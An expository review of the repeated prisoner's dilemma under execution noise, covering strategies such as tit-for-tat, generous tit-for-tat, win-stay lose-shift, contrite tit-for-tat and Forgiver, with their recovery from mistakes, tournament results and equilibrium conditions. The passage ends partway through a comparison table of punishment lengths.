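# Agent capability and cooperation in repeated games with execution noise

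## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and execution noise

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other does, but both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use the game to model situations where individual and shared interests conflict, such as when two firms could each gain by undercutting the other's price. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds and remember earlier ones, so each can respond to cooperation by cooperating and to defection by defecting.

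Real dealings also go wrong by accident. For example, someone tries to send a payment but the transfer fails, and the other side sees only that no money came. Execution noise models such accidents. With some small probability, a player's chosen move changes to the opposite one, and the partner has to respond without knowing whether the player meant it.

As players become more capable, they might cooperate more, because they make fewer mistakes of their own and are better at restoring cooperation after one. They might also exploit more, because a partner who forgives accidents will sometimes forgive a deliberate defection that looks like an accident. Few experiments have varied capability and noise together, so we need careful definitions to tell which of these possibilities a given result bears on.

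### Payoffs and the number of rounds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with discovering the game, which they had two colleagues play a hundred times in a row in 1950. In the standard notation, each player gets R (the reward) when both cooperate and P (the punishment) when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The values used here are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) gives the same values for a 2005 competition between game-playing programs, and *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test strategies that language models had written.

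The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S. This ordering makes defection the better move in any single round. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect, however, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. Repeated games usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players can't do better by taking turns defecting than by cooperating every round. Here, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, so steady cooperation, which earns each 3, is the best the pair can do.

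The incentive to defect depends heavily on how the game ends. In most modern work, another round follows each round with a fixed probability, the continuation probability δ. The expected length is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so δ = 7/8 gives eight rounds on average. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points immediately, and the partner can respond only if the game continues. The gain dominates when δ is close to 0, because the game is nearly a single round, but the partner's reaction can easily outweigh it when δ is close to 1.

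If two rational players both know which round is last, both defect in that round because no future remains to protect. In the round before it, both know that they will defect in the last one whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate there either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, repeats back to the first round. It requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain of this, even after fifty rounds of cooperation that contradict it. People do not behave this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, apart from the final few rounds. John Nash saw the early RAND experiment and thought that players could not reason back through a hundred moves.

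### The named strategies

A strategy is a rule that picks a move for every possible history of play. The simplest kind, a reactive strategy, depends only on the partner's last move. It is defined by two numbers (a, b), where a is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and b is the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. A memory-one strategy depends on both players' last moves, so it needs four probabilities, one for each outcome of the previous round. In the table below, a player's own move comes first, so CD means "I cooperated, my partner defected". All the strategies except ALLD cooperate in the first round.

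| Strategy | Rule | Probability of cooperating after CC, CD, DC, DD | Reactive form (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | Always cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1) |
| ALLD | Always defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Copy the partner's last move | 1, 0, 1, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | As TFT, but forgive a defection with probability g | 1, g, 1, g | (1, g) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | Repeat the last move after 5 or 3 points, change it after 1 or 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | none |
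| Grim trigger (GRIM) | Cooperate until the first defection by either player, then defect for ever | none once moves can go wrong | none |

WSLS is also called Pavlov or perfect tit-for-tat. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) covers the sixteen memory-one rules whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, including a one-round version of GRIM (1, 0, 0, 0). This version plays identically to true GRIM when every move goes through as intended, but errors can make their play differ. If both players accidentally cooperate in the same round after an earlier defection, the one-round version starts cooperating again, while true GRIM never does.

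### Execution noise, perception errors and noisy payoffs

Execution noise, written ε, is the probability that a player's chosen move flips to the opposite one. It is also called implementation error or, in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) and elsewhere, "trembling hands". Both players see the move actually played, and that move sets the payoffs. Suppose Ann and Ben have been cooperating and both choose to cooperate again, but Ann's move flips. Ann gets 5 and Ben gets 0. Ben sees that Ann defected but cannot tell whether she meant to. The noise is symmetric, so an intended defection can turn into cooperation just as easily. In the noisy matches that Willis and colleagues ran, each player's move had a 10% chance of flipping, independently of the other's.

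In some models, only cooperation can fail. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a study of cooperation through reputation, players who intend to cooperate sometimes lack the resources to do so. Unlike under symmetric noise, ALLD then never cooperates by accident.

Studies also differ on whether players learn of their own slips. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, told their human subjects whenever the computer had changed their own move, but never when it had changed the partner's. This is the version that fits the definition of ε above. In the 2005 competition players learned of neither kind of slip. Au and Nau work through what can follow: one player chooses C, the other chooses D, and noise flips the first player's move. The real outcome is mutual defection, but the first player goes on believing that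 it cooperated with a defector. (A player who saw its payoff could work out the truth, since the real outcome pays 1 and the imagined one pays 0.)

A perception error occurs when a player misreads a move that was carried out as intended. Suppose Ann and Ben both cooperate and earn 3 points each, but Ben sees a defection. Unless his payoff reveals the mistake, he thinks Ann has defected, and when he retaliates, Ann doesn't know why. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019) models these errors by giving each player a noisy private signal, which can be wrong for one player or both. Unlike execution noise, perception errors can leave the players with different histories of the game, so they can disagree about who defected first.

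With noisy payoffs, players don't see each other's moves and have to guess them from what they earn. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, give an example with R = 48, T = 60, S = 13 and P = 25, where chance adds or subtracts up to 24 points. A cooperator who receives 30 points may have met a cooperator and had bad luck (48 − 18) or met a defector and had good luck (13 + 17). Any payoff between 24 and 37 is ambiguous in this way. Every move goes through as chosen, so here too ALLD never cooperates by accident. Citing earlier work by Ioannou, Evans and Sesmero give this as one reason why errors of inference may damage cooperation more than errors of execution.

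### From intended to realised cooperation

Under execution noise there are two cooperation rates to keep track of. Intended cooperation is how often an agent chooses to cooperate. Realised cooperation is how often a cooperative move actually takes place. Let p be the intended rate. A cooperative move comes about either when the agent chose it and nothing went wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or when the agent chose to defect and the move flipped, which has probability ε(1 − p). Adding the two gives

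realised cooperation = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With ε = 0.1, an ALLC player cooperates in 90% of rounds and an ALLD player in 10%. No agent's long-run cooperation rate can fall outside that range. At ε = 1/8, the main noise level that Fudenberg and colleagues used, the range narrows to 12.5% to 87.5%. Noise also shrinks the differences between agents' cooperation rates. When ε = 0.1, two agents that intend to cooperate in 80% and 60% of rounds will cooperate in 74% and 58%, so a gap of 20 points becomes 16. The intended rate can be recovered from the realised rate as (realised rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

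The same correction applies to each entry of a strategy. TFT is defined as (1, 0), but when ε = 0.1 its observed cooperation rates are (0.9, 0.1), so a researcher who ignored the noise might mistake it for a slightly forgiving strategy.

The formula takes p as given, but mistakes change what players intend to do next. A TFT player's p depends on its partner's last move, so one mistake can set two TFT players retaliating against each other. In the evolutionary model of *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), any error rate above zero eliminated the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation among reactive strategies that never randomise. Realised cooperation can therefore fall both because of the mistakes themselves and because players respond to earlier mistakes, and the formula covers only the first effect.

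### What a low cooperation rate can hide

A single cooperation rate combines largely unrelated outcomes. The table shows three pairs of players at ε = 0.1, with average payoffs per round calculated from the 5, 3, 1, 0 values.

| Pair | Realised cooperation | Average payoffs | Source of the defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC and ALLC | 90% and 90% | 2.89 and 2.89 | Plain mistakes |
| ALLD and ALLC | 10% and 90% | 4.41 and 0.41 | Exploitation, plus mistakes |
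| ALLD and ALLD | 10% and 10% | 1.29 and 1.29 | Mutual defection |

A player exploits its partner when it gains by deliberately defecting while the partner keeps cooperating. In mutual defection, both players choose to defect and both do badly. The ALLD player's own cooperation rate is 10% in either case, so distinguishing exploitation from mutual defection also requires the partner's cooperation rate and the payoffs.

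Published averages sometimes allow the separation. Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o write strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then played them against one another. Under the plainest prompt and without noise, aggressive strategies cooperated in 28% of rounds against neutral ones, which cooperated in 42%. The aggressive side averaged 2.26 points and the neutral side 1.55. From these figures, we can estimate that both sides defected in roughly 44% of rounds, only the aggressive strategy defected in 28%, only the neutral one defected in 14%, and both cooperated in 14%. At most 28% of rounds can therefore count as exploitation, and probably fewer, since some of those defections may have been retaliation. The aggressive strategies outscored their partners but earned less than the 2.99 points that neutral strategies got from playing each other, so it is hard to call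 the result successful exploitation.

Plain mistakes are the hardest to identify because an accidental defection looks exactly like a deliberate one. If a partner intends to cooperate in 90% of rounds and ε = 0.1, they will visibly defect in 18% of rounds, and half of those defections will be accidents.

### Where capability could come in

Capability here means what an agent can do, as measured by a named test or property, while disposition means what it tends to choose from the options it is capable of carrying out. Greater capability could change play in a noisy game through several mechanisms, and their effects do not all go in the same direction.

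Most obviously, a more capable agent may make fewer errors of its own. It is less likely to misread the history of play or to pick a move that doesn't follow from its plan. But this doesn't reduce noise that comes from outside the agent. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, the computer flipped one move in eight on average in the main treatments, and it would have flipped a more capable subject's moves just as often.

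A capable agent may also be better at restoring cooperation after a mistake. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) describes three ways of coping with mistakes: adding generosity to a reciprocal strategy, adding contrition, or switching to WSLS. A contrite agent that defects by accident does not strike back when its partner retaliates. It can do this only if it knows that it defected by accident, so the information players receive limits how much capability helps.

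Players in the noisy game also have to tell accidental defections from deliberate ones. Au and Nau quote a British officer's story from the First World War, in which a German salvo broke an informal truce between the trenches and a German soldier stood up to apologise, blaming the Prussian artillery. In their reading, the British believed him because his side's past conduct fitted the apology. Players in the noisy game usually cannot apologise, so they have only past conduct to judge by. An agent that judges it well could forgive accidental defections without also forgiving deliberate ones.

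An agent that can predict how much its partner will forgive can also use that skill to defect exactly that much. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes tit-for-two-tats, a tolerant strategy, as retaliating only after two defections in a row. Without noise, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it averages 4 points a round, while the partner averages 1.5. Willis and colleagues describe social skills as potentially dual-use for this kind of reason, and suggest that noise can mask aggression by making it less clear whether retaliation is justified.

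More careful reasoning about the last round could lower cooperation even between agents that don't want to cheat. If the players know when the game ends, an agent that applies backward induction all the way to the first round has an argument for defecting in every round, while a less careful agent would cooperate until near the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it perhaps unfortunate that cooperation in models of this kind comes from a lack of knowledge or ability rather than from an additional capacity. A game that continues with a fixed probability δ has no known last round, so backward induction has no starting point.

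## How one mistake spreads, and which strategies recover

Suppose Ann and Ben both follow the same strategy and cooperate in round 1. In round 2, noise flips Ann's move to a defection, and it changes no other move. The table shows what happens next, with Ann's move first in each cell.

| Strategy of both players | Round 1 | Round 2 (Ann's slip) | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
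| TFT | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| GTFT, if Ben retaliates and Ann forgives | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC |
| WSLS | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |
| GRIM | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD |

Suppose Ann and Ben both play TFT, and Ann defects by mistake in round 2. In round 3 Ben copies her defection, while Ann copies his cooperation from round 2. They then swap moves every round, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A single noise event ends mutual cooperation at least until the next one (Hutter, 2023, *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

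Two GTFT players can fall into the same feud, but in each round the player due to retaliate forgives with probability g and so ends the feud. The expected number of retaliations after one slip is (1 − g)/g, which is two when g = 1/3 and nine when g = 0.1.

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) restores cooperation two rounds after a mistake. Ann's accidental defection earns her 5 points, so she defects again, while Ben earns 0 and switches to defection. Their mutual defection earns them only 1 point each, so both switch back to cooperation.

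Two GRIM players cooperate until either one slips, which happens after about 50 rounds on average when ε = 0.01 and about 10 rounds when ε = 0.05. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) groups GRIM with strict TFT as strategies in which a slip sets off a cascade of retaliation. A second slip can end the retaliation between two TFT players, but no number of further slips will restore cooperation between two GRIM players.

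Hutter calls a strategy self-cooperating if one noise event causes only a limited number of defections when the strategy plays a copy of itself. GTFT (on average) and WSLS meet this standard, while TFT and GRIM do not. He also asks that a strategy be cooperation-inducing, meaning that a partner who works out the best reply to it ends up cooperating. The two requirements are in tension because a player who quickly forgives an accidental defection may also forgive a deliberate one.

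### Why two TFT players average 2.25 points

A second slip during a TFT feud can either restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Suppose the last outcome was CD, so Ann now intends to defect and Ben intends to cooperate. If Ann's move flips, both cooperate and the feud ends. If Ben's move flips instead, both defect and keep defecting until another slip. Errors therefore move the pair in and out of every outcome.

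We can work out how often each outcome occurs from what two TFT players do when nothing goes wrong. CC leads to CC, DD leads to DD, CD leads to DC, and DC leads to CD. Each outcome has exactly one predecessor, so if the players spend a quarter of their time in each outcome, they also intend each one a quarter of the time.

Noise then changes some of these intentions. The pair plays CC if it intended CC and neither move flipped, if it intended CD or DC and only the defection flipped, or if it intended DD and both moves flipped. The total probability is

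¼ [(1 − ε)² + 2ε(1 − ε) + ε²] = ¼.

The same sum applies to the other three outcomes, so an equal split stays equal from one round to the next. No other split does this, because with any noise every outcome can follow every other. Each player's average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, which is what two players would get by choosing each move with a coin toss.

This result doesn't depend on the noise level. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) also reports, in more general terms, that TFT's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels.

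The noise level does determine how long the decline takes. In round t, a TFT player facing a copy intends to cooperate with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^(t − 1).

The cooperation rate's distance from one half halves about every seven rounds at ε = 0.05 and about every 34 rounds at ε = 0.01. A game with δ = 7/8 lasts eight rounds on average, and at ε = 0.01 the players still intend to cooperate 93% of the time in the eighth round. The collapse of TFT is thus a result about long games and hardly matters in a short game with rare accidents.

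### Long-run cooperation between reactive strategies

The same approach gives the long-run cooperation rate for any reactive strategy (a, b) that plays a copy of itself. Let x be the rate at which each player intends to cooperate. By the earlier formula for realised cooperation, the partner actually cooperates at the rate

y = ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

The player then intends to cooperate with probability a after each cooperative move and b after each defection, so

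x = ay + b(1 − y) = b + (a − b)y.

Substituting the first equation into the second and collecting the terms in x gives

x = [b + (a − b)ε] / [1 − (a − b)(1 − 2ε)].

For TFT, a = 1 and b = 0, so the formula becomes ε/(2ε), or 0.5. For GTFT with g = 1/3 and ε = 0.05, the numerator is 1/3 + (2/3)(0.05) = 0.367 and the denominator is 1 − (2/3)(0.9) = 0.4, so x is about 0.917. The realised cooperation rate is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.917, or 87.5%, and each player averages 2.86 points.

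The degree of generosity, g, matters a great deal. The table compares plain TFT with two possible values of g from Grim (1996), 0.1 and 1/3.

| Probability of forgiving (g) | Intended cooperation at ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 76% | 68% |
| 1/3 | 98% | 92% | 86% |

When accidents are rare, a little forgiveness is enough. With g = 0.1, a feud lasts nine retaliations on average, which is tolerable if the next accident is 50 rounds away. At ε = 0.1, the pair has an accident about every five rounds, so new feuds begin before old ones end.

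### How much forgiveness is safe

More forgiveness always raises x between two copies, so ALLC would be the best choice by the formula alone. But g has an upper limit because a partner can exploit too much generosity. Molander shows that a player can add some unconditional generosity without exposing itself to exploitation, and we can find the limit by working out what a self-interested partner would do against GTFT.

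GTFT responds only to its partner's last move, so in a long game where accidents are very rare, the partner has three policies worth comparing: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between the two.

Alternating earns T in the round of the defection. In the next round the partner cooperates, and earns R if GTFT forgives or S if it retaliates. Compared with steady cooperation, the partner gains T − R once and then loses R − S with probability 1 − g. The defection doesn't pay as long as

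(1 − g)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

Defecting every time earns T whenever GTFT forgives and P whenever it doesn't. Steady cooperation earns R, so it is at least as good when

gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, or g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

GTFT has to satisfy both conditions, so the most generous safe value is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The left-hand term is the limit for deterring a partner from defecting occasionally and then returning to cooperation, and the right-hand term is the limit for deterring a partner from giving up on cooperation altogether. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the overall limit is 1/3, the one that deters occasional defection.

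The payoffs can change this number considerably. *The Pavlov Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a game with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Both terms then equal 2/3, so GTFT could safely forgive twice as often.

The limit also falls when accidents are common or the game is likely to end soon. The same comparison gives a limit of about 0.29 at ε = 0.05 in a long game. With no noise and δ = 7/8, the limit is about 0.24, because the game may end before GTFT can retaliate.

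A value of g = 1/3 is slightly too generous at ε = 0.05. A partner who always intends to cooperate earns 2.86 points a round against it, while one who always intends to play the opposite of their own last actual move earns 2.91. A partner skilled enough to find the second strategy would gain only 0.05 points a round by using it, but would lower the GTFT player's average from 3.01 to 2.16.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

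WSLS relies on a simpler kind of coordination. A WSLS player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and defects if their moves differed. Two WSLS players see the same pair of moves, so they always intend to do the same thing. They intend to cooperate unless exactly one of their moves flipped in the previous round, so

x = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.05 this is 90.5%, close to the 91.7% for GTFT with g = 1/3. The recovery involves no randomness, and the players don't need to agree on who was at fault.

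Against ALLD, though, the same rule works badly. The WSLS player cooperates and gets 0, switches to defection and gets 1, then treats 1 as a bad payoff and switches back, so it cooperates in every other round. It averages half a point per round, while ALLD averages (T + P)/2 = (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as the reward for mutual cooperation.

Noise breaks this tie in the defector's favour. At ε = 0.05, ALLD earns about 2.93 points against WSLS, while WSLS earns 2.78 against itself. With these payoffs, a partner who works out how to play against WSLS has no reason to cooperate. In the game from *The Pavlov Strategy*, where (T + P)/2 is 1.5 and R is 2, defecting every round is clearly worse than cooperating.

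WSLS can also exploit other players. If a WSLS player defects by accident against ALLC, it earns 5 points, and the strategy's rule is then to keep defecting until another slip occurs. At any positive ε, it therefore cooperates in only half of rounds. At ε = 0.05, the WSLS player averages 3.83 points and ALLC averages 1.58.

The strategy's reputation rests largely on evolutionary simulations. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) simulated mixed populations of probabilistic strategies with mutation and selection, and reported that the strategy's success was unexpected. *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise* (Kraines and Kraines, 1995) studied a wider family of Pavlov strategies that learn at different speeds. These reached mutual cooperation with many kinds of partner, though some could exploit them somewhat. Mutants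 that learned much faster than the rest of the population tended to overreact and couldn't invade it.

### Contrite tit-for-tat

GTFT forgives at random, so it forgives deliberate defections as often as accidental ones. Contrite tit-for-tat instead uses a player's knowledge of its own mistakes. It tracks whether each player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting when the rule required cooperation, and regains it by cooperating once. The contrite player defects when it is in good standing and its partner is not, and otherwise cooperates.

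Suppose both Ann and Ben follow this rule and Ann defects by mistake. She loses her good standing and Ben defects in response. Ann cooperates while Ben retaliates, which restores her standing. She accepts his defection as deserved, whereas under TFT she would copy it a round later. Both cooperate from then on. The mistake leads to one retaliation, compared with an average of two for GTFT at g = 1/3. In a long game the intended cooperation rate is (1 + ε)/(1 + 2ε), or 95.5% at ε = 0.05.

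A deliberate defector gains little from a partner's contrition, because a contrite player accepts punishment only for its own lapses and still retaliates against unprovoked defection. The table below compares all the strategies at ε = 0.05 in a very long game, using payoffs calculated from their rules.

| Strategy | Intended cooperation with a copy | Average payoff with a copy | What ALLD earns against it |
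|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 100% | 2.95 | 4.70 |
| Contrite TFT | 95.5% | 2.90 | 1.33 |
| GTFT (g = 1/3) | 91.7% | 2.86 | 2.45 |
| WSLS | 90.5% | 2.78 | 2.93 |
| TFT | 50% | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| GRIM | 0% | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Contrite TFT recovers better than GTFT and gives ALLD no more than TFT does. But it works only if Ann knows that her move flipped. If she knows only Ben's moves and what she intended to play, his retaliation looks unprovoked and she retaliates, just as a TFT player would. Ben doesn't need to know whether Ann's defection was an accident, since he responds the same way in either case.

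Contrition works only if the players agree about who defected first, so the strategy fails under perception errors even when both players know exactly what they did themselves. Suppose Ann cooperates but Ben sees a defection. Ben thinks Ann has lost her good standing, so he defects in the next round and considers himself justified. Ann cooperates in that round, and Ben considers the matter settled. But Ann knows she did nothing wrong, so she treats Ben's defection as an offence and defects in the following round, just as he returns to cooperation. Ben sees her defection as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. The defections alternate until another error interrupts them, and each player averages 2.5 points a round, as in a TFT feud.

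### Tournaments with noise

The calculations so far mostly pair a strategy with a copy of itself or with a constant defector, whereas a tournament tests it against many different partners. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments around 1980, and TFT won both. The 63 rules from the second became a standard set of opponents. Axelrod (1993), *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)*, describes a program that plays them against one another with an adjustable amount of noise.

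Wu and Axelrod used these 63 rules to compare the three remedies for noise. According to Hutter, they entered GTFT, contrite TFT and WSLS against the full set, and each move had a 1% chance of flipping. GTFT and contrite TFT performed strongly and WSLS performed poorly. Wu and Axelrod also ran ecological simulations, in which rules that score well become more common. They concluded that GTFT is highly effective when its partners have not adapted to noise, that contrite TFT does even better when they have, and that WSLS is not robust.

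The way these strategies repair mistakes suggests why partners matter so much. If a contrite player slips against an ordinary TFT player, it accepts one retaliation and cooperation resumes. If the TFT player slips, the contrite player retaliates, the TFT player copies the retaliation, and the two keep retaliating in turn. Contrition therefore fixes only its own player's mistakes in this pairing, whereas GTFT can end the cycle whoever started it. Two contrite players can repair slips by either side, and faster than GTFT would.

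WSLS has a different problem with TFT. After either player slips, the pair cycles through three outcomes: one player defects alone, then both defect, then the other defects alone. Each player averages 2 points a round, less than in a feud between two TFT players. After running the surviving code of all 63 rules from the second tournament, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that many entrants had designed their rules to resemble TFT or to cooperate well with rules like it. The problem with TFT would therefore lower WSLS's score in that field.

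Knight and colleagues first ran the tournament 25,000 times without noise, and TFT won about 63% of the runs. They then flipped each move with a probability of 1%. The mean cooperation rate across the field fell from 75% to 65%, and many rules changed rank. TFT fell from first place to outside the top ten. Matches averaged 151 rounds, so a typical noisy match contained about three slips. By the formula for two TFT players, this much noise lowers their average intended cooperation over a 151-round match to about 66%.

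One entry that overtook TFT was Otto Borufsen's more elaborate version of it, which includes steps for escaping from alternating defections and from mutual defection. It finished third in the original tournament and tenth with noise. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have built in error correction if the rules had mentioned noise.

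The winner of the noisy tournament cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly below the average for the field, while TFT cooperated in 70%. Rules that cooperated less than their partners tended to do better. This doesn't contradict Wu and Axelrod, because the noisy rerun contained only the original 63 rules, without GTFT or contrite TFT. But a high rank under noise is not evidence that a rule recovers well from mistakes, because a rule can also rank high by taking more from partners who cooperate more than it does.

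Forgiving defections can lose few points even when none are accidental. Knight and colleagues also ran a noiseless tournament that added a later set of strategies to the original 63. GTFT with g = 0.33 came third with 2.819 points a round, just ahead of TFT with 2.812. Most strategies in that tournament were cooperative, so few exploited GTFT's generosity.

### Taking turns, and the Forgiver strategy

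In all of these games, both players move at the same time. In many exchanges, though, one person does a favour and the other decides later whether to return it. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies a game in which the players strictly take turns. On each turn, a player can give up some payoff to raise the other's by more. Each move flips with probability ε, and players don't notice their own slips, unlike in the definition of execution noise used above.

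Taking turns changes which strategies recover. If Ann slips under TFT, Ben defects on his next turn, Ann copies him on hers, and both then defect on every turn until another accident. WSLS recovers when moves are simultaneous, because both players see a round of mutual defection and switch back to cooperation together. When they take turns, one player switches back while the other is still defecting, and the attempt fails. After a single slip, each player ends up cooperating on only one turn in three. *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wedekind and Milinski, 1996) likewise reports that in theory WSLS wins only when players move simultaneously.

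The strategy that does recover is Forgiver, named by Zagorsky and colleagues. It cooperates as long as the partner cooperates. After a defection it defects once, then returns to cooperation whatever the partner did in the meantime. Suppose Ann and Ben both use Forgiver and Ann defects by mistake. Ben defects once in response, and Ann then defects once in response to him. Ben then returns to cooperation, Ann does the same on her next turn, and both are cooperating again by the third round.

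Zagorsky and colleagues compared all 26 deterministic strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can follow. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and ε = 0.05, two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each over 100 rounds. Two TFT players earned 104.5 each, two WSLS players 106.5 each, and two unconditional cooperators 190 each. ALLD earned 148.4 points against Forgiver, less than Forgiver earned against a copy of itself.

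In 10,000 simulations, populations started as random mixtures of the 26 strategies, and the strategies that scored better spread. The populations settled on a cooperative mixture in 77% of cases, and Forgiver made up 82.6% of that mixture. Another 18% settled on GRIM and 5% on ALLD. When the benefit was only 2, GRIM took over in 52% of cases and the mixture containing Forgiver emerged in 33%. Forgiver is not evolutionarily stable by itself, because TFT and some unconditional cooperators can enter its population.

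For an endless game, Zagorsky and colleagues also derived how valuable cooperation must be before Forgiver can keep ALLD out:

benefit / cost > (2 + ε − ε²) / (1 − 2ε).

The required ratio is about 2 when accidents are extremely rare, about 2.3 at ε = 0.05 and about 2.6 at ε = 0.1. More noise makes forgiveness more necessary for recovery, but it also raises the ratio needed to make forgiveness safe from defectors.

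Forgiver's advantage depends on the order of moves as much as WSLS's does. *The Condition for Generous Trust* describes both GTFT and Forgiver as returning to mutual cooperation soon after a mistake. For Forgiver, this is true when players alternate moves. But if they move simultaneously and Ann defects by mistake, Ben retaliates in the next round while Ann cooperates. Ann then retaliates just as Ben returns to cooperation, and the two keep retaliating in turn indefinitely, as two TFT players would.

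## When cooperation can be an equilibrium despite mistakes

A strategy can recover well from mistakes and still fail because a self-interested player would abandon it. Two ALLC players resume cooperation immediately after every slip, but either would earn more by switching to ALLD. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone.

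In a cooperative equilibrium, Ann cooperates because Ben would punish her for defecting. If both players intend to cooperate in every round, Ben can infer that any defection he sees is an accident caused by execution noise. He still has to punish some defections, because if he let them all pass, Ann could start defecting on purpose. Cooperation therefore requires some punishment of innocent mistakes. Whether cooperation is still worthwhile depends on the payoffs, the noise level and how long the game is likely to last.

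### The condition for GRIM

GRIM is the easiest strategy to analyse because the game has only two phases. The cooperative phase lasts until the first visible defection, and the punishment phase never ends. Let V_C and V_D be the total points a player expects from now on in the cooperative and punishment phases.

The cooperative phase survives a round only if both players' actual moves are cooperative. If Ann intends to cooperate, this happens with probability (1 − ε)². If she intends to defect, it happens only when her move flips and Ben's does not, with probability ε(1 − ε). Her decision to defect therefore raises the chance of punishment by

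(1 − ε)² − ε(1 − ε) = (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε).

Punishment costs her V_C − V_D, and only if the game continues. GRIM is therefore an equilibrium when

one-round gain from defecting ≤ δ(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)(V_C − V_D).

We only need to check whether a player can gain by defecting once and then returning to GRIM, because if no single defection brings a gain, no series of defections will either. In the punishment phase, Ann has no reason to cooperate, since Ben will try to defect whatever she does.

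Take ε = 0.05 and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a partner who intends to cooperate, Ann expects 2.9475 points if she intends to cooperate and 4.7025 if she intends to defect, so defecting gains her 1.755. When both intend to defect, each expects 1.1475. The cooperative phase is therefore worth 1.8 points more per round than the punishment phase, and it survives to another round with probability δ(1 − ε)². This gives

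V_C − V_D = 1.8 / (1 − 0.9025δ).

Substituting this into the condition gives 1.755 ≤ 3.123δ, so δ must be at least 0.56. The table shows the same calculation for other noise levels.

| Noise (ε) | One-round gain from defecting | Extra points per round in the cooperative phase | Lowest δ for GRIM | Average game length at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 rounds |
| 0.05 | 1.76 | 1.80 | 0.56 | 2.3 rounds |
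| 0.1 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 2.8 rounds |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 6.8 rounds |

Noise reduces the temptation to defect, but it reduces the deterrent faster. Above a noise level of about 0.25, no continuation probability is high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium depends on the payoffs as well as the noise. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, cooperating cost a player c and gave the partner b, with δ = 7/8 and a main noise level of 1/8. Without noise, GRIM would be an equilibrium whenever b/c was at least 1.14. With noise, the condition above raises the minimum to about 1.57. They report that ALLD was the only equilibrium in their treatment with a ratio of 1.5. The other three treatments, with ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, had cooperative equilibria.

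### How long a punishment should last

GRIM can satisfy this condition and still produce very little cooperation, because two GRIM players never return to cooperation after the first slip. A higher δ makes the condition easier to satisfy but lowers the average payoff, because more of the game takes place after the first slip.

A shorter punishment does less damage. Fudenberg and colleagues include T2 among the strategies their subjects might have used. After either player defects, T2 defects for two rounds and then returns to cooperation, whatever happened in those rounds. The table compares it with GRIM at ε = 0.05, using the same method.

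| Strategy of both players | Lowest δ for an equilibrium | Average payoff at δ = 0.875 | Average payoff at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
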